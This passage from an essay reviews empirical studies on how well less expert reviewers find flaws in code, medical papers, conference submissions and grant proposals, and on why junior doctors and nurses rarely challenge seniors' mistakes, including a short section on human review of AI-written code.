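The researchers found no effect of the checklists that they could distinguish from chance. With the general checklist, 16 of 35 reviewers found the log problem and 20 found the password problem. With the shorter one, 19 of 41 found the log problem and 28 found the password problem. The groups were small, so a modest benefit is possible. But many reviewers missed the planted flaws even though both checklists included items that pointed to them. One reviewer with a checklist noticed that the code used MD5 and thought it was a good choice, not knowing that it was insecure.

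Reviewers with only an instruction did about as well here as those with a checklist, so some of the advantage that Chauvin and colleagues' novices had over journal referees in checking trial reports may have come simply from knowing what to look for. But a checklist may help more with trial reports, because checking whether information is present takes less background knowledge than judging whether a method is secure.

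Years of experience did not significantly predict detection in either experiment. People who reviewed code more often did better in 2021, but not in 2022. Both times, the researchers tested many characteristics at once. With samples of this size, they could have missed a moderate advantage for more experienced reviewers. They may also have partly hidden such an advantage by adjusting for habits that come with experience, such as thinking about security while writing code.

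Participants' later comments suggest that familiarity with a particular flaw matters more than years in the job. The only person who found the log problem without a prompt worked at a bank that had warned its staff about exactly this mistake. Many who found the SQL injection said it was common or that they had dealt with it before. A junior developer who has just taken a security course could well have an advantage here over a senior developer who has never had to think about attackers.

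Neither Braz experiment included a version of the code without vulnerabilities, and the researchers scored only whether people found the planted flaws. The instruction may therefore have made reviewers better at telling safe code from unsafe code, or just more willing to report problems. The volunteers were also probably keener than the average reviewer. In 2021, 472 people opened the welcome page and 146 provided usable results.

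### Familiarity with the code

Everyone in these experiments was new to the code, so the experiments can't show whether knowing the code helps. Researchers have used project records to study that question. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied Chromium OS, the open-source version of the operating system on Google's laptops. From about 400,000 reviews, they collected 516 in which a reviewer had caught a security defect. They also traced defects discovered later back to the changes that caused them, and so identified 374 reviews in which someone had approved a change containing a defect.

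The odds of catching a defect were higher if the reviewer had taken part in a larger share of the file's earlier reviews (an odds ratio of 1.83). They were slightly lower for each extra review the person had done across the whole project (an odds ratio of 0.99), which adds up for people who had done hundreds. Total reviewing experience was closely correlated with the amount of code the reviewer had written, so the researchers could not separate the two. On these figures, a relative newcomer to the project could be a better choice than a veteran who is less familiar with the file.

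Paul and colleagues suggest that frequent reviewers may be tired or rushed, or that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach people to spot security problems. Teams may also send their most experienced reviewers the hardest changes, and those reviewers would then miss more defects even if they were better at finding them.

In the same records, the researchers found no significant relationship between the author's experience and whether the reviewer caught the defect. They had expected reviewers to examine changes by experienced authors less carefully and so miss more defects. This result is mildly reassuring, but they did not look separately at inexperienced reviewers paired with experienced authors.

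Other field data link unfamiliar contributors to later defects. In *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (2016), Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues examined six releases of two large open-source systems, Qt and OpenStack. They looked only at modules in which all changes had been reviewed, and calculated how much of each module's recent code changes and reviewing each developer had done. Modules were more likely to have defects after release if a larger proportion of their contributors had done no more than 5% of either. The relationship was statistically significant in five of the six releases.

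Having more contributors who had written little of a module's code was not by itself associated with more defects. Modules with more contributors who had written little but reviewed a lot tended to have fewer defects. Between 67% and 86% of a module's contributors had only reviewed changes to it, and in Qt about half of these reviewers were core developers. So a reviewer who has written none of a module's code may be one of the team's most senior developers, and may know the module well from reviewing it.

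These studies can't show that unfamiliar reviewers let defects through. A complicated or troubled module may need a larger number of occasional contributors and also have more defects, whoever reviews it. Thongtanunam and colleagues adjusted for the size of each module and how much it had changed, but didn't measure difficulty directly. They also counted people who write code along with people who review it, and an occasional author may introduce more bugs.

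The measure also partly reflects how many people worked on a module. No more than 19 people can each have written more than 5% of a module's changes, and the same limit applies to reviewing, so if dozens of people are involved, many must fall below the threshold. The researchers dropped the number of contributors from their analysis because it was too closely correlated with the measure. To isolate the effect of familiarity, a project would have to assign reviewers to changes at random.

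One experiment suggests that a tool can supply part of what reviewers familiar with the code know. Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, gave some of their 48 participants a tool that showed how much the code's author had worked on the project and how many bugs the file had had. Those with the tool judged the risk of changes better and found more defects, though they weren't significantly faster. The tool probably helps for the same reason as the security instruction, by showing reviewers where to be careful, since it doesn't explain how the code works.

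### Which defects reviewers catch and miss

Most changes made in code review address style and maintainability, such as confusing structure or poor documentation, rather than faults in what the program does. A less experienced reviewer is in a good position to point these out. If the aim is code that other people can understand, a competent newcomer's confusion is evidence of a problem. But programmers disagree about style, so there is no reference standard for measuring a detection rate, and a construction that everyone else on the team knows may also confuse a newcomer.

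For faults in what the program does, the Chromium OS records allow a comparison between kinds:

| Security defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between tasks running at once | 182 | 23 |
| Wrong calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Revealing data or resources to the wrong part of the system | 15 | 35 |
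| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Failing to control who has access | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues collected the caught and missed defects separately, so the proportions in each row are not detection rates. Overall, 58% of the reviews in their sample had caught a defect, but that figure only reflects how many of each kind they found. The differences between rows are more informative, though the collection method affects these too. They found the caught defects by searching reviewers' comments for words such as "race", "overflow" and "deadlock", which favours defects that people describe in those terms. They could include a missed defect only if somebody discovered it later. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, criticize research on code review for often focusing on known vulnerabilities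 and neglecting the weaknesses in code that can lead to them.

Still, the differences are too large to dismiss. Reviewers did well on faults that can be seen in a few lines of code. For example, some functions in the C programming language copy text without checking whether it fits, and a reviewer only has to recognize their names. A wrong calculation takes more thought, but the evidence is usually on the screen. Logic errors are not always easy to find, though. The holiday program in the 2021 experiment also contained an ordinary bug that affected an unusual case, and only 76 of the 146 reviewers (52%) found it.

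Missing checks are harder to find because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. Every line of the holiday program could look correct to someone who never wondered what would happen if an employee bought minus five days. The SQL injection was also a missing check, but the database command was visible, and many programmers have learned to be suspicious of such commands. Reviewers who lack security training could probably learn to spot other missing checks from similarly memorable examples. But however carefully they read, they won't catch a flaw like the use of MD5 unless they know the specific fact that makes it a flaw.

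Familiarity probably matters most for faults that depend on distant code. If a program reserves some memory and never releases it, the omission is often visible within one function. If it releases the memory and another part of the program uses it afterwards, the reviewer has to know which part runs first. Reviewers in the Chromium OS sample caught nearly all the defects of the first kind and almost none of the second. They also missed more defects when a change touched several directories. However, they caught a high number of mistakes in coordinating simultaneous tasks, which can also involve distant code. Paul and colleagues take this as a sign that the project's developers know the subject well, but the search terms may explain part of the high number.

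A junior who pays attention can therefore probably find many local faults in an expert's code, including the slips that experts make when they hurry. A junior who is new to the project is at a disadvantage in finding faults that depend on distant code, but even the project's regular reviewers often missed these, so an organization that relies on review to find them would have a problem whoever its reviewers were.

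### Reviewing code written by AI

People now review code written by AI agents, sometimes for tasks that the reviewer could not have done as well or as fast. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), a large comparison across programming languages, found that AI-written code was structurally simpler and more repetitive than human-written code, and prone to particular defects such as assigning the wrong value to a variable. Many of these defects should be local faults, which human reviewers are relatively good at finding, but the comparison did not test reviewers.

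Programmers say they are stricter when reviewing AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 65% said they initially trust an AI-written change less than a human-written one. If they still had doubts after reviewing a change, 44% said they would refuse to approve an AI-written one, compared with 19% for a human-written one. For AI-written changes, they were also more likely to want to reason through the critical cases themselves and less willing to accept passing tests as sufficient evidence. An earlier survey, *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025), found less of a difference, with 40% of participants distinguishing between reviewing AI-written and human-written code.

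In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool. The researchers varied which passages carried the label so they could compare how different people read the same lines with and without it. Reviewers spent up to 60% longer looking at labelled code, with the largest increase for more complex passages. But their eyes moved across labelled and unlabelled code in similar steps, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they inspected the labelled code no more thoroughly.

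Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so their study cannot show whether the extra time helped. Rahman and colleagues summarize two other experiments that looked at performance. Tang and colleagues told some of their 28 student participants that a language model had written the code, and these students put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision, labelled as the work of either a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions.

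None of these studies compares how many faults people find in AI-written code and in equally difficult code by human experts, so they don't show whether people can still check an AI that programs better than they do. Singh and colleagues also found that developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, which is the most relevant result here. If AI agents write code that is harder to follow, more of its faults will probably go unnoticed, even if reviewers distrust it.

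Reviewers also get less help with AI-written changes than with human-written ones. A person who wrote a change can usually explain it, and reviewers decide how carefully to look partly from the author's record and knowledge of that part of the system. The colleague who submits an AI-written change may not understand it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29% named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written changes. Rahman and colleagues also cite studies of public projects reporting that many changes submitted by AI agents receive no human review.

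## Finding flaws in a study's design and reasoning

A badly designed study can have a complete report with no arithmetic errors. If the doctors running a trial can steer healthier patients towards the new treatment, those patients will probably do better even if the treatment is useless, and recalculating the averages won't reveal why. The reviewer has to imagine how things could have gone wrong, as with a missing check in a program. This sounds like work for experts, so a less expert reviewer would have to do it as well as qualified referees do.

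### How much ordinary referees find

In an experiment at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, researchers sent 607 reviewers three papers, several months apart, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on peer review and predatory publishers. The standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9 errors, so some reviewers found far more than others.

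The papers were published reports of randomized trials, with flaws the researchers had deliberately added. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) chose trials of medical records and communication because these subjects matter in every branch of health care. A lack of specialist knowledge should therefore not have held many reviewers back.

In all three papers, reviewers noticed biased randomization (assigning patients by something other than chance) more often than any other error. Medical referees probably know this error as well as programmers know SQL injection. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors concerning the study's context. Close reading may not be enough to find these, since the evidence can be in other research or in the circumstances of the study.

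More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper pointed out the biased randomization, compared with less than 40% of the others, who also found fewer errors overall. About a third of the first paper's reviewers did not recommend rejection, although it had nine major errors.

Reviewers may also have noticed errors they didn't write down. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor who had taken part in such an experiment, wrote to *Times Higher Education* that nobody had asked her for a more detailed list. She was sure that many others would, like her, "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline". Schroter and colleagues also thought some reviewers might have stopped once they had found enough to justify rejecting the paper. This could explain some omissions by reviewers who recommended rejection, but not why the others, who had no such reason to stop, found even fewer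 errors.

An earlier trial at the *BMJ*, led by Fiona Godlee, had a similar result. It is one of 22 trials covered in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016). In 1998, Godlee's team sent 420 reviewers a paper with eight planted weaknesses, and the 221 who replied commented on an average of two. The researchers hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. Neither condition detectably changed how many weaknesses reviewers mentioned, so fear of offending the authors was probably not the main reason they mentioned so few.

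In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues tested reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, an American specialist journal, with an invented manuscript that contained ten major errors. The 203 people who reviewed it missed about two thirds of the errors, and 68% did not notice that the conclusions didn't follow from the results.

A qualified referee working alone thus seems to find between a quarter and a third of the serious errors in such papers. The share may be lower for ordinary manuscripts. Schroter and colleagues note that the *BMJ* would not normally send its reviewers papers this poor, and radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare, which suggests that people notice less when there is less to find. Either way, a novice would not have to find many of the errors to match these referees.

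### What training changes

The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to three groups. Between the first and second *BMJ* papers, one group attended a one-day workshop on assessing randomized trials, another received the same material to work through at home, and the third received no training.

| | No training | Workshop | Package at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
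| Major errors found in the third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more error than untrained ones. On the third, about six months later, the gap was 0.5 to 0.7 errors and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for performance on the first paper. The untrained group had partly caught up, perhaps through practice. Even the untrained group's figures may overstate how many errors reviewers typically find, because weaker reviewers tended to drop out. Those who reviewed only the first paper found 2.11 errors in it, while those who continued found 2.67.

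Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, which was the right recommendation for all three papers. But the experiment didn't include a sound paper, so trained reviewers may just have become more severe. The same may be true of reviewers who were told to look for security problems in code.

The participants expected the training to help more than it did. Of the workshop participants who answered, 81% expected their reviews to improve. Editors rated the reviews of the second paper on a five-point scale, and the workshop group scored only 0.16 points higher than the untrained group, while the group with the package scored 0.29 points higher. Schroter and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.4 would not matter to an editor.

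A trial with trainee doctors showed a similar contrast. Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017), in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, asked 78 neurology residents to review five papers, each with ten planted errors. Half had a senior colleague to discuss their reviews with. At the end, these residents agreed more strongly that the exercise had improved their understanding of research methods (3.69 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.61 for those without a mentor). Yet both groups scored lower on a final test of statistics and epidemiology than on the test at the start, which had different questions. The mentored group's score fell by 8.5 percentage points and the other group's by 13.9, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups' final reviews were of similar quality, scoring 3.25 out of 5 with a mentor and 3.06 without.

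Wong and colleagues planted the errors in this trial as teaching material, and they set out to measure knowledge, confidence and the general quality of the reviews rather than how many errors the residents found. Only the quality scores give any indication of how residents compare with experienced referees. Before any mentoring, the residents' reviews of the first paper averaged 3.46, while the *BMJ*'s reviewers had averaged 2.71 on the same kind of scale. Different people rated reviews of different papers, so this does not show that the residents were better, but it gives no reason to think they were much worse.

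Bruce and colleagues found no improvement in reviews when reviewers received training, mentoring or feedback, across five comparisons that included one with 50 new reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The training, mentoring and feedback were all brief compared with a degree in statistics or a career in research.

### Whether seniority helps

In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) tested whether reviewers' backgrounds predicted the quality of their reviews. Over four years, editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* rated 2,856 reviews on a scale from 1 to 5. The 306 reviewers had answered questions about their careers. Academic rank, formal training in assessing research and experience of leading a funded project made no detectable difference. Even statistical models that combined all the characteristics could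 hardly predict which reviews would be good, scoring 0.52 and 0.53 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

The abstract names relative youth, defined as less than ten years' experience after training, as one of two clear exceptions, based on the analysis that adjusts for other characteristics. The body of the paper reports different results. Before adjustment, the less experienced reviewers had 1.66 times the odds of writing an acceptable review rather than an unacceptable one, and 1.31 times the odds of writing an excellent review rather than a satisfactory one. After adjustment, youth did not significantly predict either outcome. Working in a university hospital significantly predicted both, as did having assessed grant applications for an acceptable review and sitting on an editorial board for an excellent one. The younger reviewers may have done slightly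 better only because of other things they had in common, such as where they worked.

Other journals provide better evidence for an effect of age. *The characteristics of peer reviewers who produce good-quality reviews* (Evans, McNutt and Fletcher, 1993) studied 201 reviewers at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. An editor who didn't know who had written each review judged 43% of the reviews to be good. Reviewers under 40 did better, even after adjustment for other characteristics. Assistant professors and fellows wrote good reviews 51% of the time, associate professors 39% and full professors 37%, but the differences between ranks could be due to chance.

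In the study's best-known comparison, a reviewer who was under 40, came from a top institution, was well known to the editor and didn't know who the authors were had an 87% probability of writing a good review. The probability was 7% for a reviewer with none of these advantages. But according to Callaham and Tercier, only 4% of the reviewers had all four, which is about eight people.

Callaham and Tercier also summarize a 1998 study by Black and colleagues, who analysed reviews of 420 manuscripts at the *BMJ*. Reviewers under 40 and those trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but these characteristics explained only 2% of the variation in quality. Academic appointments and publication experience made no difference. In an older study at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, Stossel found that high-ranking reviewers known as leaders in their field had the smallest proportion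 of good reviews and were the most likely to refuse to review.

Callaham and Tercier suggest that younger reviewers may be more motivated and have more time. The evidence on time is mixed, since Black's team found that reviewers who spent longer did not write better reviews. Selection could also explain why younger reviewers do better. An editor may invite a famous professor because of the name but invite a 35-year-old only after seeing good work. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* also stops using reviewers who regularly write poor reviews. The young reviewers in these studies may therefore be better at reviewing than the average young researcher.

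These studies measured how highly editors rated a review, which depends only partly on the errors it identifies. The scales also reward constructive comments and remarks on whether the research question is important. Still, at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, reviewers with high ratings also tended to report more of the flaws in a test manuscript. If senior reviewers were much better at finding errors, they would probably have received higher ratings, and they did not, though a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.

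### Selected novices at a computing conference

In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) recruited people with much less experience than a doctor under 40 with a university post. They invited master's students and junior PhD students at five leading American universities to try out as reviewers for ICML 2020. Most participants did not meet the conference's usual requirements for publications and reviewing experience.

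Each candidate reviewed one of 19 machine-learning papers, and 134 of them submitted a review. The researchers and an outside expert assessed the reviews, as did the papers' own authors for 14 of the papers. Fifty-two candidates impressed everyone who read their reviews, and these 52 became reviewers for the conference. A senior researcher was available to answer their questions, and the organizers sent them examples, extra reminders and corrections of common faults. Many of their first drafts, for example, discussed the authors instead of the paper. This help took about half as much work as one meta-reviewer's job (the equivalent of an area chair's).

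At the end, meta-reviewers who didn't know which reviewers were novices rated reviews as failing to meet expectations (1 point), meeting them (2) or exceeding them (3). The novices averaged 2.26 and the main pool 2.08. Reviewers the organizers had invited for their experience or past performance averaged 2.11. Main-pool reviewers from the novices' five universities also averaged 2.11, which suggests that the novices' advantage didn't come from attending prestigious institutions.

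This is an impressive result for people who would not normally have been allowed to review. But the experiment compared the best 39% of the novices with the whole main pool. If the organizers had given the main pool the same test and kept only the best 39%, its average would presumably have risen too. The 82 rejected candidates did not review for the conference, so the experiment can't show how well a typical student would have done.

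The study also can't show how much the mentoring contributed, because all the selected novices received it. The novices also had the advantage of reviewing only three papers each, while the main pool averaged 5.4. Their papers matched their interests more closely too. They had asked for 99% of the papers they got, compared with 88% in the main pool. They may also have tried harder because it was their first time. Stelmakh and colleagues discuss an analysis of NeurIPS 2020 in which first-time reviewers also got higher ratings than people who had reviewed for major conferences before, although the difference was smaller.

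The ratings are also a poor measure of how many errors reviewers caught. The organizers did not define quality, and Stelmakh and colleagues warn that meta-reviewers may have judged it by something easy to see, such as length. The novices' reviews averaged 4,759 characters, compared with 2,858 for the main pool's. A meta-reviewer can quickly see that a review is long and detailed, but has to study the paper to find out what the reviewer missed. A long review of minor points can therefore look better than a short one that identifies a fatal gap in a proof.

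Several researchers whose papers were reviewed in the trial said the candidates had found errors or important typos, but there were also complaints about reviews with serious factual mistakes or dismissive criticism. At the conference itself, the selected novices rated their own expertise lower than reviewers in the main pool rated theirs (2.83 versus 2.98 out of 4), yet were just as confident in their reviews (3.05 versus 3.03). The novices did not give significantly lower scores than the main pool, although novices in a companion experiment were biased against resubmitted papers.

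Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that junior reviewers could check technical details such as proofs while senior researchers judge a paper's importance. This seems sensible, but the experiment did not test it. None of the studies described here gave novices and senior reviewers the same papers, including sound ones, under the same conditions.

### Reviewers from outside the specialty

Senior researchers can also be less expert than the author if they work in a different field. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, examined the effect of evaluators' distance from the field in an American medical school's grant competition for research on endocrine (hormone) diseases. The researchers divided 150 short proposals into ten sets of 15 and gave each of 142 evaluators one set at random, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs.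 The evaluators included specialists in these diseases and people who had never published on them. Most were senior to the applicants, and on average they had about ten times as many publications. They worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals.

Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each proposal was to an evaluator's own work by comparing the proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's publications. Evaluators gave lower scores to closer proposals, with a difference of about one point on a ten-point scale between the closest and most distant pairs. Random assignment rules out the possibility that specialists got worse proposals. The difference was still 0.86 points when the researchers compared scores by the same person, so specialists being stricter in general doesn't fully explain it.

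Boudreau and colleagues conclude that specialists notice more problems. But specialists could also score their own subject more harshly without noticing anything outsiders miss. Average scores can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose half of the proposals have a hidden flaw. One specialist finds every flaw and takes two points off each flawed proposal, while another finds none and takes one point off every proposal. Both specialists' average scores fall by one point.

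Boudreau and colleagues tested whether evaluators were protecting their own interests. A specialist who wanted to hold back rivals might be especially hard on proposals that were both highly original and close to their own work. They found no sign of this, nor any difference between senior and junior evaluators in how they responded to distance. But these tests used only 689 of the pairs and were imprecise. The estimate for close and original proposals was −0.38, with a standard error of 1.06, so a large effect in either direction remains possible. Evaluators can also be strict about a familiar subject without any selfish motive.

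Rankings are more informative, because taking a point off every proposal leaves their order unchanged. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals by the closest evaluator's score instead of the average of all evaluators, proposals moved by about 32 places on average. Much of this could be chance, since one person's opinion varies more than the average of 14. The researchers therefore adjusted the specialists' scores for distance and for how generous each person was. Among the better proposals, the specialists' ranking then differed even more from the group's. The researchers take this as evidence that specialists can see subtle differences in quality. But nobody knew which proposals were best, so the specialists' ranking was not necessarily more accurate.

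Some results fit less well with the idea that specialists saw more flaws. If specialists could all see the same flaws, one might expect their scores to vary less than outsiders' scores, but they didn't. Evaluators were asked about a proposal's likely impact, not its soundness, so an outsider might give a high score because the idea seems more important or original than it does to a specialist.

Danielle Li's study of committees at the US National Institutes of Health, as summarized by Boudreau and colleagues, compared the committees' decisions with an outside standard, a citation-based measure of quality. The decisions matched this measure more closely when a proposal cited committee members' work. Those members probably knew the subject well, so specialist knowledge seems to have improved their judgement. But the committees also favoured such proposals, whereas the evaluators at the medical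 school marked down work close to their own. The committees knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals together, which may explain the difference.

Specialists probably notice more, although the medical school experiment can't prove it. Whichever explanation is right, a high score from an outsider is weaker evidence that a proposal is sound than the same score from a specialist, who tends to give lower scores. All the evaluators were accomplished medical researchers at one institution, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how a physicist or a layperson would have scored the proposals.

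An outsider can still help by knowing something that the authors and the usual referees don't. Bruce and colleagues found two trials of this idea, both at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*, which randomly assigned some manuscripts to a statistician as well as the usual reviewers. In the two trials combined, the final versions of manuscripts were 0.58 standard deviations better when a statistician had reviewed them (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98).

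The evidence is limited. The researchers analysed only 105 manuscripts in total, and one trial had results for just 43 of its original 82. They also used a scale that measures how fully and clearly a paper describes the research, not how good the research is. A statistician can persuade authors to explain how they chose their patients, but nobody can correct biased randomization once the trial is over. Detecting the most serious flaws would therefore do little to raise a paper's score.

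Part of the improvement may also have come from having another reader. But reviewing with a reporting checklist did not improve manuscripts at the same journal, even though Chauvin and colleagues' novices found more reporting gaps with a checklist than the usual referees did without one. The statisticians' training therefore probably contributed something that a checklist did not.

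## Speaking up to a senior doctor

A resident (a doctor training in a specialty) who sees a consultant make a mistake in the operating theatre may say nothing. The resident may have only a few seconds to speak up, in front of colleagues and sometimes the patient, and may also need a reference from that consultant. A journal referee, by contrast, can write a critical report in private, usually anonymously, and leave the editor to deal with the author.

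The term "authority gradient" came into medicine from aviation. St.Pierre, Scholler and colleagues (2012), in *Äußern Assistenzärzte und Pflegekräfte sicherheitsrelevante Bedenken?*, trace it to a 1987 book on pilots. Their opening example is the 2010 crash of an Air India Express plane at Mangalore, which killed 158 people. Investigators concluded that the first officer failed to challenge the captain's many errors, and that the captain ignored the concerns he did raise because he voiced them so meekly. Doctors seem to expect more deference than pilots do. In a survey the paper cites, 40% of senior surgeons and 25% of senior anaesthetists agreed that inexperienced team members should not question the decisions of experienced ones, compared with 2% of pilots.

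### Noticing an error without mentioning it

St.Pierre's team tested anaesthesia staff from a German university hospital during a simulator course. On each of 18 days, a senior anaesthetist worked through three simulated cases with colleagues from the same department. The researchers then secretly asked the senior anaesthetist to make seven mistakes in the next case, which involved a patient with a blocked bowel.

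The senior left the gas supply off, a valve in the wrong position, the suction device in its packaging and a tube in the patient's stomach, and skipped a test of the anaesthetic machine. The senior then gave two potentially fatal orders. The first was for succinylcholine, a muscle relaxant that can stop the heart of someone with high potassium, which this patient had. The second was for metoprolol, which slows the heart, when the patient's blood pressure had already collapsed. The researchers had told the senior to ignore hints and half-hearted objections but to give way to anyone who stated the problem clearly.

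The study tested 41 residents and 18 nurses. The paper's summary lists 59 physicians because it also counts the 18 seniors who made the mistakes. The residents had a median of 3.5 years of experience, compared with 13 for the seniors. The nurses had more experience than the seniors, with a median of 16 years, but lacked the seniors' medical training.

Staff could put the first four mistakes right without a word, for example by turning the valve while the senior talked to the patient. When people noticed one of these mistakes, they fixed it silently 65% of the time and spoke up 35% of the time. A silent fix protects the patient as well as an objection does, though the senior learns nothing from it. The other three mistakes left no such option. The percentages in the paper imply these counts:

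| Mistake | People who faced it | Noticed it | Said something | Stated the problem clearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the stomach tube in | 59 | 31 | 12 | 5 |
| Ordering succinylcholine | 56 | 38 | 13 | 7 |
| Ordering metoprolol | 58 | 44 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 173 | 113 | 32 | 13 |

People noticed 113 of the 173 mistakes, or about two thirds (the paper gives 66%). They spoke up about 32, which is 28% of the mistakes they noticed (the figure the paper reports) and 18% of all the mistakes. Of these 32 challenges, 13 were clear, 8 named the problem once without pursuing it, and 11 were only hints. Staff therefore objected clearly enough to change the senior's mind in only 8% of the 173 cases, although a written test might have suggested that they would catch most of a senior's errors.

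More people said they noticed the metoprolol order than any other mistake, but fewer mentioned it at the time. The order came during a crisis, when there was little time to argue. The simulated patient's heart stopped soon after the dose, so everyone knew the order had been wrong by the time the researchers asked about it. Some people who had only felt uneasy may have later believed they had noticed the mistake when it happened.

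The opposite mistake is also possible because, as St.Pierre and colleagues point out, someone who had been afraid to speak might prefer to say they hadn't noticed the problem. If everybody had noticed everything, the share who spoke up would fall from 28% to 18%. Either way, most people who recognized a dangerous act said nothing about it.

The patients fared somewhat better than the individual figures suggest, because each senior worked with three or more people and one clear objection was enough to stop a drug. The paper reports that patients received succinylcholine in 87.5% of cases and metoprolol in 98.3%, but these are the shares of participants who did not object clearly. The 98.3% can't be a share of the 18 simulated patients, since 17 out of 18 is 94.4% and the next possible figure is 100%. If the seniors followed their instructions, the seven clear objections to succinylcholine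 could have protected up to seven of the 18 patients. Some participants may also have kept quiet because a colleague had already spoken.

### The reasons people gave

When the researchers asked why people had said nothing, the most common answer was no answer at all:

| Reason for silence | Share |
|---|---|
| Could give no reason | 37% |
| Found the order odd but did not want to raise it | 23% |
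| Trusted the senior blindly | 12% |
| Deferred to the senior's authority | 12% |
| Thought that seniors ignore the rules anyway | 8% |
| Did not feel responsible for this patient | 6% |
| Did not know how to say it | 2% |

The paper describes these percentages sometimes as shares of participants and sometimes as shares of cases, so they are best read as a rough ranking. The figure for authority is probably too low, because the senior was in the room during the discussion and St.Pierre and colleagues suspect that people chose more polite explanations. Those who found the order odd or trusted the senior blindly had also put the senior's judgement above their own. If they are included, deference explains nearly half of the silences.

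Some participants had previously seen a real patient need resuscitation after the same kind of drug error, and still did not object. They usually said that the senior doctor must know what he or she was doing. That is usually a reasonable guess, because consultants are right most of the time and a resident who finds an order strange has often just missed something. One of the eight residents interviewed for *Facing hierarchy* (Garber, Posner and colleagues, 2022) described the doubt this way: "maybe it's because I'm actually wrong. I am learning, right?" But the doubt is useful only if it leads the resident to ask a question, which does little harm compared with a cardiac arrest.

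St.Pierre and colleagues add that popular seniors also risk going uncorrected. People who have only seen a consultant make good decisions may stop checking that consultant's work, even if the consultant would welcome a correction. Both fear and admiration can therefore keep people silent, and making seniors more likeable would reduce only the fear.

Still, rank itself matters. In *To err is human. To speak up?*, Murphy describes a study in which residents were much less likely to speak up about unprofessional behaviour by a senior physician than by a nurse or another resident. For *Barriers and Facilitators to Surgical Trainee Psychological Safety*, Chen, Pradarelli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 surgical trainees at nine American teaching hospitals. The trainees wanted to ask more questions but feared being judged, and they described seniors humiliating people in public. Nurses seem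 to be in a similar position. According to *Development and Evaluation of a “Speak-Up” Program for Patient Safety*, they are more likely than other health workers to recognize safety problems but less likely to raise them.

### Nurses and the unknown doctor

In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment in which a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned nurses on 22 hospital wards and told each one to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. None of the nurses knew him, hospital rules did not allow them to take such an order by telephone, and the label on the box gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose. All but one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, which was in fact a harmless capsule, and an observer stopped them before they reached the patient. About half of the nurses said afterwards that they had noticed the excessive dose.

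Hofling's team also described the situation to other nurses and asked what they would do. Ten of 12 qualified nurses and all 21 nursing students said that they would not give the drug. Much of the later research relies on questionnaires. In one example from *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, nurses imagine that a senior colleague and friend has given a patient the wrong antibiotic dose, and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they are to ask her to report it. Their answers may show what nurses think they ought to do, but the contrast between what nurses said and what they did in Hofling's study suggests that it is risky to treat such answers as predictions.

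In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published a version with a very different result. The caller gave the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff and ordered an overdose of Valium, a sedative the nurses knew well, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were prepared to give the dose. Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, and attitudes had changed in the meantime, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. But knowing the drug must have made it easier for the nurses to recognize the overdose and be sure of it, and a colleague's agreement makes a nurse feel less alone in objecting.

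In both experiments, the order came by telephone, so a nurse could hang up and check it with somebody else. In an operating theatre, the senior doctor is present and may expect the resident to act at once.

### Whether an approachable senior helps

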